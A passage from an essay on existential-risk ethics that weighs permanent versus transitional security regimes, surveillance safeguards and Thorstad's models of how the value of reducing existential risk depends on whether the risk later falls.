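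A temporary security regime could become permanent, which is a serious problem for the transitional view. MacAskill expects very fast AI progress to give rulers strong reasons to secure their power at least temporarily. One of his examples is widespread surveillance, which would also reduce dangers such as widely accessible bioweapons. Surveillance adopted for these reasons would be very close to a transitional regime, and its founders might sincerely intend to end it but still leave their successors the means to continue it.

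The public might not object to a permanent regime. MacAskill points out that if rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually of children, they could create a population that approved of their rule. Such a regime could win every fair vote on its future without surveillance.

Ending a regime on schedule wouldn't necessarily undo its effects. If the first settlers of other star systems can hold them indefinitely, a regime that lasted only fifty years could help decide who those settlers were.

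Persistence is not always bad, though. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have made some liberal values last a very long time by writing them into the Constitution. A permanent regime would need similarly entrenched limits on its rulers, since its risk of tyranny could fall towards zero only if those limits were as hard to remove as the ban on weapons. Some lock-in would then be necessary to avoid a worse kind.

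### Security first, reflection afterwards

Ord's answer is that humanity should first reach existential security, then take its time working out which future would be best, and only then try to bring that future about. He calls the middle stage the Long Reflection and suggests it might take centuries or more. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues have suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million.

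During a long reflection, people would avoid irreversible decisions. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes MacAskill's description of a civilisation with far greater technology than ours that spends tens of thousands of years not really trying to move to the stars. Somebody would have to stop anyone who didn't want to wait. MacAskill thinks that small spacecraft carrying AI and tiny robots could build whole industries in other star systems, so a single launch might be enough to start settlement. The reflection might therefore need preventive policing even after there was a defence against every weapon.

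If the authority protecting a period of reflection carried a 0.05% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, the chance of that outcome would be 14% over 300 years, and over 10,000 years it would be almost certain. Keeping the chance below 5% over 10,000 years would require a yearly risk under about one in 200,000. A short reflection looks much safer than a long one, unless the authority needed to protect it is very weak.

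EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports a deeper objection from Stocker and Hanson, that humanity would already have to make many of the important decisions to become secure. Hanson rejects the whole plan in his post *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). The objection is strong against a world surveillance system, because its founders would have to settle who governs, what people may keep private and which risks justify force. It is much weaker against security from clean air and good vaccines, which leave most moral questions open.

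### Who speaks for humanity

Plans like Ord's refer to what humanity will decide, but in practice particular people would decide. Sears (2020) argues in *Existential Security* that security policy should aim to protect humankind as a whole, because policies built around national security can't deal with threats to everyone and could even make them worse. An arms race is one example.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but warn that a powerful group could pursue its own interests while claiming to act for the species, as states have often done when using violence in the name of civilisation. They fear that a "global security elite" would carry out the policy within the existing hierarchy of countries.

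Bostrom's argument gives some reason to worry about lasting security regimes. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He isn't recommending this, but his case for prevention would not by itself rule out a very unfair regime.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks, and the difference affects how long a regime lasts. A threat is direct and looming, so emergency powers against it have a natural end. A risk is a standing possibility of harm, perhaps distant and uncertain, so governments that treat every risk as an emergency can always find a reason to keep their powers.

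Their criticism doesn't show that prevention is unnecessary, and people whom a regime treated unfairly might still prefer it to extinction. But unfairness would also weaken the regime, because countries that had no say in the rules would have more reason to cheat or leave. A regime that served only a few countries might therefore lapse more often.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom illustrates the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism" by quoting a writer named Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might obey the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and control of them could eventually pass to people acting out of panic, malice or overconfidence in their own judgement.

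Bostrom suggests that building a security system early would be safer than rushing one through in a crisis, but this depends on how likely the crisis is. Suppose a carefully designed system had a 2% chance of ending in tyranny and a rushed one had a 20% chance. Building early would then be safer only if the chance of such a crisis were above 10%. Bostrom adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be acceptable in return for protection against attacks, which a rushed system might not provide in time.

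The 2% figure is the weak point because a standby system might go unused for a very long time before a crisis, and a risk of 0.05% a year would add up to 2% in about 40 years. Building early is easiest to defend when people expect the danger soon or can build something that would be of little use to a tyrant.

### Separating security from control of everything else

The simplest safeguard is Bostrom's narrow mandate, which covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns, so countries could still differ about everything else. This would preserve two of the checks critics of world government most want to keep. Officials could still see how people lived elsewhere, which Caplan thinks brought down past tyrannies, and people could still leave a badly governed country. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people could not "vote with their feet" under a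 world government.

Police with a narrow mandate could still prevent catastrophes very reliably, but the mandate would limit what they may punish far more than what they must watch. Someone preparing a pathogen may look much like someone making yoghurt, so the system would have to observe both. The list of forbidden acts would also have to grow as people discovered new weapons, and whoever could add a weapon to the list might also add a protest movement. The list would need to be limited to acts that threaten mass destruction. Requiring only that an act be widely condemned would not be enough protection, since large majorities have often condemned harmless minorities. There would also be a financial temptation to widen the mandate, because Bostrom's suggestion that the Panopticon could pay for itself relies on using it against ordinary crime.

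Better information design could reduce how much people see of each other. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe systems that allow information to be used only for an agreed purpose. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can show whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Cryptography can similarly let a computer analyse an encrypted recording that its operator cannot view. Other tools let outsiders check that the data is genuine and that the computer ran the intended analysis.

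In principle this could protect privacy without letting more attackers through, because the software would still examine everything. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, an officer would look at the average innocent person's recording about once every 2,700 years. That would be far less intrusive than letting officers watch whomever they liked. But it would be expensive, since analysing encrypted data can take far more computing than analysing ordinary data. And some attackers would get through if officers couldn't see enough context to tell whether an alarm was real.

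The harder problem is deciding who may change what the software looks for. Trask and colleagues call this flow governance and warn that any overseer who holds sensitive information may need an overseer too. The problem would be worse in a prevention regime. Attackers could learn to evade the search rules if the regime published them, but if it kept them secret, the public couldn't be sure that the software was searching only for weapons. The regime would also have to update the rules within hours of a dangerous discovery, leaving little time for careful review.

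Bostrom would therefore divide control of the system among several independent parties. The benefit depends on how many of them have to agree. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with a 1% chance of being unavailable or refusing when the system has to start and a 10% chance of falling under the control of a would-be tyrant.

| Keys needed | Chance that the system fails to start | Chance that the tyrant has enough keys |
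|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |
| Any three of five | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| All five | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |

Each extra key required makes tyranny less likely but a failure of prevention more likely. Having more keyholders can reduce both risks. If any 13 out of 25 could start the system, the chance of tyranny would fall to about one in six million and the system would almost never fail to start. But this assumes that the keyholders are independent, and 25 governments that all depended on one superpower would be little better than one. It might also take too long for enough of the 25 keyholders to answer.

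The arrangement also needs a default for when the keyholders disagree. If the system stops, an ordinary political quarrel could cause a lapse in security. If it keeps running, a minority could prevent anyone from ever switching it off. Neither default avoids both problems, so divided authority eases the dilemma but does not remove it.

Expiry dates are least suited to prevention that must never fail, because a political dispute can end a regime while the danger remains, as happened with Section 702. If a regime were reviewed every 25 years, and each review had a 2% chance of ending it by mistake, the reviews would add 0.08 percentage points to the annual lapse rate, nearly doubling the earlier model's rate of one lapse per thousand years. That added risk would be tolerable for a transitional regime lasting a century, but not for a permanent one over 10,000 years.

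Expiry could still work for parts of the regime. The ban on building a weapon might continue by default, while officials' terms, secret search rules and any new powers would end unless legislators renewed them. A mistake would then reduce the regime's reach without leaving everyone exposed. MacAskill's escape velocity is a reason to keep these terms short and to stop officials from using one term to arrange the next.

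### Who could declare the danger over

A transitional regime also needs someone to decide when its work is done. Its staff would know most about the attacks they were stopping, but they could lose their jobs and power if it ended. Elected legislators would have a better claim to decide, though they might trade their votes for concessions on unrelated issues. Independent scientists could test whether a defence worked, but they couldn't decide for everyone else how much freedom would justify accepting a small remaining risk.

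It would make sense for scientists from rival countries to judge the defences and for legislatures to then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. For biological weapons, at least, much of the evidence could come from tests done while the regime was still running. Examiners might release harmless particles in buildings to see whether the filters caught them, or hide traces of an unfamiliar but harmless microbe in wastewater to see how soon laboratories detected it.

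The public would have trouble checking the result, because attackers could use a full report to learn which attacks the defences couldn't stop. The examiners might publish success rates without describing the attacks, and scientists from rival countries could confirm the rates. People would still have to trust that the examiners had thought of the right attacks.

The risk of tyranny gives a rough guide to how long to keep testing. If that risk is 0.05% a year, another 20 years under the regime adds about a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. The wait is well worth it if it cuts the chance of a fatally mistaken declaration from 10% to 5%. Once another year of testing lowers that chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, staying in the regime is more dangerous than leaving it. Nobody could measure either risk precisely, and an agency that wanted to survive could always argue for another year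 of testing.

Ending the regime in stages could reduce the harm if it ended too early. It might stop live monitoring first but keep its equipment and trained staff for a few decades, in case the defences failed. That would help against bombs that destroy one city at a time, since people could restart the monitoring after the first attack. It would help much less against a pathogen that had already spread around the world by the time anyone noticed it. The danger of turnkey totalitarianism would also remain for as long as the equipment did.

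## What follows for the value of reducing existential risk now

Surviving this century matters more if many good centuries are likely to follow, so how long safety could last affects how much it is worth spending to reduce existential risk today. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high risk usually weakens the case for this spending, unless the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Many people assume instead that greater danger strengthens the case.

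He argues against the "astronomical value thesis", which holds that the best ways to reduce existential risk today are astronomically valuable. He accepts most of his opponents' ethics, so he disagrees with them almost entirely about the numbers. Like them, he adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, gives future people full weight, and judges an action by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

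### Why the level of risk cancels out

The starting model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is

$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged. The gain is *fv* whatever the initial risk, so a 10% cut is always worth a tenth of a century's value. If the risk is 20%, the cut lowers it to 18%, which gives a 2% chance of saving the world. A saved world lasts five centuries on average, counting this one, so the expected gain is 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2%, the chance of saving the world is only 0.2%, but a saved world lasts 50 centuries on average, so the expected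 gain is the same.

High risk looks even worse for the thesis if we compare equal percentage-point reductions. A one-point reduction is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%.

If the risk is the same in every century, even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century. With 8 billion people alive, reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth about ten months of one person's life, while reducing it by a tenth would be worth 80 billion years of life. The work can therefore still be important under constant risk, but its value depends on how large a reduction people can achieve and what it costs, as with any other good cause.

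### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may have more people living better lives, so Thorstad tries several rates at which the value of a century could grow. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries as good as the present one. The tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one in the second row, a hundred times in the third, and a thousand times in the fourth.

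| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Astronomical values appear mostly on the right of the table, where the risk is low. The last row might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume it occupies would grow as the cube of time. Thorstad thinks this is too optimistic. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and expansion would have to start soon to matter much, because at a risk of 20% per century civilisation has only about a 1% chance of lasting another 20 centuries.

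Exponential growth would overturn Thorstad's conclusion. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite when each century is at least 25% more valuable than the last, which requires growth of only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad answers that such growth can't continue forever, and that a person a million times richer isn't a million times better off.

A single large jump in the value of future centuries is harder for Thorstad to dismiss. In the discussion of his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader pointed out that humanity uses a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and suggested that value might rise steeply and then level off, with a typical future century worth more than a billion times this one. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered growth of this shape and that it would be interesting to work out.

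On a rough calculation, if the risk stayed at 20% per century forever but every century after the tenth were worth a billion times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 11 million present centuries. If the jump in value came after 50 centuries, the cut would still be worth about 1,400, but after 100 centuries the jump would add almost nothing. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires value to grow slowly or late, as well as risk to stay high. It is far from clear that a billion times the energy would make a century a billion times better, but an early jump would matter a lot even if it made each century only a few thousand times better.

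### Cuts that last

Some efforts could reduce risk for longer than a century. In Thorstad's first model, eliminating the risk for the next *N* centuries is worth exactly *N* centuries. An international institution that removed all existential risk for 300 years and then closed would add three centuries, because the old risk would return.

A cut of *f* in every century, forever, is worth

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{r}$$

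If existential risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. The value grows without limit only as the cut approaches 100%, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve such a cut. Partial cuts are worth surprisingly little because, for example, civilisation would not be expected to last much longer at a risk of 18% per century than at 20%.

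### If the danger soon ends

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result far more. Thorstad represents it with a risk of *r* for *N* centuries, followed by a much lower risk *r<sub>l</sub>* forever. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then

$$f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than one century. The second term is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future.

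With a 20% risk for two centuries, a 10% cut takes two percentage points off this century's risk. Civilisation still has to survive the next century, which it has an 80% chance of doing, so the cut raises its chance of reaching safety by 1.6 points. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, the safe future is worth 999 centuries. The second term is 0.016 × 999, or about 16 centuries, and the first adds only 0.04. If the later risk is 0.01%, the total is about 160. (The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160 for the 0.1% case, but his own table and formula give 16.)

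| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk now has great value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of death each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of a long life and should do a lot to improve that chance. The second is almost certain to die within the year and might as well enjoy the time that is left.

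His formula also shows when a higher estimate of the present risk strengthens the case for reducing it. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries when that risk is 20%, but only 2 when it is 2%. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries at the higher risk and 1.4 at the lower. In general, the cut adds most to the chance of reaching safety when the risk per century is about 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger, but only briefly, can therefore consistently think that reducing the danger is enormously valuable.

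### If safety depends on a regime

Thorstad doesn't say what would keep the later risk low. If that requires a prevention regime, whether the risk stays low depends on how often the regime lapses and whether it will ever become unnecessary.

As an illustration, the next table applies Thorstad's formula to the earlier invented model of lapses, again with two centuries at 20% risk and a 10% cut in risk now. In cases where the danger ends, the risk afterwards is one in a million a year, or 0.01% per century.

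| What follows the two dangerous centuries | Expected length of that future | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent regime that lapses every 70 years | 310 years | 0.08 |
| Permanent regime that lapses every 1,000 years | 3,100 years | 0.5 |
| The same, but people restore it in a month on average | 546,000 years | 87 |
| Regime that lapses every 1,000 years, until the danger ends after 10,000 years on average | 240,000 years | 38 |
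| The same, but the danger ends after 100 years on average | 980,000 years | 156 |
| Lasting safety without a regime | 1 million years | 160 |

A regime that lapses once in a thousand years leaves a later risk of about 3% per century, so the cut in today's risk is worth only about half a century. If the same regime is needed for only a century or so, the cut is worth about 300 times as much. The policing and the danger today could be the same in both cases.

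These figures treat every century as equally good. Centuries under a harsh regime might be worth less, and a permanent tyranny could make later centuries so bad that reaching them would have no value.

### A small chance of lasting safety

*High risk, low reward* concludes that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive. Critics reply that an inconclusive argument may be enough. Someone might give a 10% chance to the optimistic case, in which the cut is worth 160 centuries, and otherwise expect the risk to stay at 20% forever. The cut is then worth about 16 centuries in expectation, nearly all of it from the optimistic case. That case contributes more than half of the total at any probability above about one in 1,600.

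The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), argues that even if a model implying low stakes deserves 99% confidence, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is still high stakes on average. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that even a 0.01% chance of a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people outweighs anything achievable in the short term.

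When readers first put this argument to Thorstad in 2022, he accepted the arithmetic but not the probability. Existential risk would have to rise, soon fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever, and few quantities in nature behave like that. Without a specific argument for this path, he suggested, its probability might be less than one in a million, or perhaps less than one in a billion. At one in a million, the 160-century case would add about six days to the value of a cut in risk otherwise worth ten years.

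Thorstad's 2025 essay develops the reply. The strong version of the hypothesis claims that risk is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. Anyone can invent other stories with huge stakes. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>. Since countless such stories compete and at most one can be true, nearly all of them must be extremely improbable, so a supporter of the hypothesis has to argue for a probability of 1% instead of assuming it.

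Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove any particular probability, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. A good reason for the second claim, which he didn't spell out there, is that most people want to avoid extinction and some work to prevent it, while nobody is working towards endless carols.

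One reader of the 2022 post, comparing the hypothesis with its rivals, argued that existential risk was low for most of human history, since otherwise people would probably not be here. If it is high now, as Thorstad's opponents believe, it has already changed a great deal. It may stay high or fall again, and the reader saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. Others replied that risk might also swing up and down or drift at random, and that many such patterns would keep it high on average. The reader conceded part of this, but still thought that general considerations could lower the probability of lasting safety only to between 10% and 0.1%, not to one in 100,000. In the example, the cut is worth 16 centuries at 10% and a quarter of a century at 0.1%.

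Thorstad has a positive reason to expect the risk to stay high, since his opponents think the danger comes from powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. But a probability as low as one in a million that the risk will fall is hard to defend when there are specific arguments that it will. Cheap pathogen detection, clean air and self-sufficient settlements may all disappoint, but they are real reasons to expect lower risk. Many of his opponents would add the argument from AI, which he sets aside.

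Lasting safety doesn't require a sudden fall in risk either. Suppose the risk in the *N*th century from now is 20%/*N*, so that it is 20% this century, 10% in the next and 6.7% in the one after. Civilisation then has no chance of lasting forever, but about a 14% chance of lasting a million years. Counting only those million years, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 43 centuries. The expected length of the future can therefore be very large even when the chance of surviving forever is zero, and this gradual decline seems less peculiar than the one Thorstad describes.

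His argument about exceptions is stronger. In the 2022 discussion he distinguished a risk that falls and never rises again from one that falls but sometimes returns to present levels or higher. The second pattern would greatly reduce the value of action today, and he thinks it is the more natural one to expect for anyone who isn't relying on superintelligent AI. A permanent regime that occasionally lapses would produce this second pattern.

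### How often the argument can be used

Even if supporters are right about the 1% probability, it lowers the value of reducing existential risk a hundredfold. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". If someone starts out thinking that the best work on the far future is 10<sup>15</sup> times better than the best work on present problems, a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup> for the time of perils lowers that to 10<sup>10</sup>. Doubts about the moral theory, the size of the future population and whether the future will be good may each remove more zeroes. Thorstad thinks a supporter can perhaps appeal to a small probability once, but not a dozen times.

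Repeated appeals also raise the separate problem of fanaticism, which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else. Some writers avoid it by ignoring very small probabilities. Thorstad mentions proposed thresholds ranging from about one in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) down to five in 10<sup>16</sup> (the philosopher Bradley Monton). Greaves and MacAskill reply that society's chances of affecting the far future are well above such thresholds. They point out that cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a one in a million risk, and they think $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Thorstad answers that this figure has to be multiplied by the probability of every other assumption in the argument.

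The objection is serious for futures with 10<sup>52</sup> people, but much weaker for the examples here. Acting on a 1% chance that a 10% cut is worth 160 centuries doesn't mean betting on tiny probabilities. A cut of two percentage points would be an ordinary, if very ambitious, public goal.

### The Rethink Priorities study

In *Charting the precipice* (2023), David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that a strong version of the time of perils argument would need. In this version, misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, is the main present danger, and aligned AI then brings lasting safety. Six of the premises concern the present danger, five the power of aligned AI to reduce it, five the value of the future, and two the moral framework.

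Several of the premises involve the choice between permanent and transitional prevention. Bernard sees two ways to escape the danger of biological weapons. Technology might favour defence, or at least not favour attack, or AI might stop people from using the weapons. He thinks existing evidence can't settle whether technology will develop that way, and that using AI for prevention could be politically impossible if it took too much surveillance. An aligned AI would also have to stay aligned indefinitely and stay out of bad actors' control. These last two conditions matter much more if the AI has to police the world forever than if it only has to help invent a vaccine.

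Bernard gives no probabilities for the premises, but concludes that a low credence in the whole argument seems reasonable. He thinks anyone relying on this argument alone would have to be willing to act on probabilities below 1%.

If Bernard's 18 premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold would be 15%. At 80% each it would be 1.8%, and at 70% about 0.16%. In the 160-century case, a 10% cut would then be worth roughly 24, 3 and 0.35 centuries. But the premises are not independent. An AI able to block every rival AI could probably deal with many other threats too, so the chance that all the premises hold should be higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Bernard also says that some of the premises may be unnecessary, and that safety might come without AI. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore a poor way to use his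 list, though the list is a good guide to what could go wrong.

### What a real programme might buy

Whether any of this matters in practice depends on how much it costs to reduce existential risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that well-known estimates put this cost far too low.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the total over all time. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, given room for 10<sup>16</sup> future people over a billion years. But if the risk is constant, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many of Bostrom's allies think the risk is now, so the seemingly small reduction in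 total risk would require an immense reduction in the risk per century. This criticism, from Thorstad, is decisive if the risk stays constant. If the risk will soon fall to almost nothing, an action today can change the total directly, so this dispute too depends on whether we live in a time of perils.

Another mistake is to ignore every danger except the one under study. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% in every century. Using their highest estimate of that risk, 2% per century, the programme would cost about 13 cents per year of life gained. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, as Thorstad assumes, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, or to $3.1 million using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of biological extinction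 risk. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities gain a year of life for about $100.

These results depend heavily on the biological risk. Ord estimates it at about 3% this century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. With those figures, a programme that worked only in this century would cost about $140 per year of life, not far from the charities' cost.

Shulman and Thornley's earlier estimate that $400 billion could cut existential risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points allows a similar comparison. The table shows what that would cost, assuming a constant population of 8 billion and about 40 more years of life for each person alive now.

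| Who counts, and what the future holds | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now | $1,250 |
| Everyone, with the risk constant at 1.85% per decade | $90 |
| Everyone, with a permanent regime after two centuries that lapses every 1,000 years | $20 |
| Everyone, with lasting safety after two centuries | 7 cents |

In the first row, each life saved costs $50,000, about ten times what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. A philanthropist who cares only about people alive now should therefore probably buy the nets. Counting only American lives, the programme would cost about $1.2 million per life saved, but American regulators will usually accept more than $10 million. The United States could therefore justify the whole $400 billion by the safety of its present citizens, without any view about the far future.

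Thorstad agrees that some work on existential risk may be justified in this way and says his argument does little to challenge it. Rethink Priorities suggests that, over the next few generations, such work may be about as cost-effective as global health or farm animal welfare. But the figure of 0.1 points is a guess. If the money bought a tenth as much safety, every cost in the table would be ten times higher, and only the cost in the last row could compete with that of the charities. With a permanent regime, the programme would cost about $200 per year of life, twice as much as the charities.

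### What each view favours

Those who think few people would attack expect the risk to be low already. On this view, it makes sense to help people alive now, keep cheap precautions, and avoid remedies that could be worse than the danger, such as universal surveillance.

For someone who expects prevention to be permanent, making institutions durable is more valuable than making this century safer. Under the regime that lapses every thousand years, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century, whereas making lapses 10% rarer for as long as the regime exists is worth about two centuries. But the improvement has to last thousands of years to be worth that much. If it wore off after three centuries, as Thorstad might expect, it would be worth only about a fifth of a century.

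Research into a defence that would turn the permanent regime into lasting safety could be even more valuable. In the same example, such a defence would add almost a million years, so research with better than a one in 12,000 chance of finding one would be worth more than the 10% cut. This argument relies on a small probability, so Thorstad's warnings apply to it. The chance could also be zero if Bostrom is right that some weapons may have no possible defence.

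The transitional view gives the strongest reasons to act quickly. In the earlier example with an average wait of a century and no regime, making catastrophe 10% less likely each year raises the chance of reaching safety from 50% to 52.6%. Bringing the defence 10% closer has the same effect, because the chance depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Setting up a regime that lapses every thousand years raises the chance to about 98%. Once the regime is in place, bringing the defence 10% closer adds only 0.3 percentage points. If the average wait is 10,000 years, though, shortening it by 10% adds 2 percentage points, because the regime is likely to fail before the defence arrives.

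Those who expect richer societies to buy more safety have reason to support growth and better regulation together.

Thorstad, by contrast, argues that people who think the risk is high and will stay high have less reason to protect later generations or save money for them, and more reason to help people alive now. A 20% risk per century works like a discount of about 0.22% a year on everything in the future, so a benefit a thousand years away counts for only about a tenth as much as one today.

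Some measures are valuable on several views. Clean indoor air would prevent ordinary illness every winter, reduce the danger from an engineered pathogen this century, and form part of a defence that might one day make surveillance unnecessary. Its benefits to people alive now don't depend on how long civilisation lasts.
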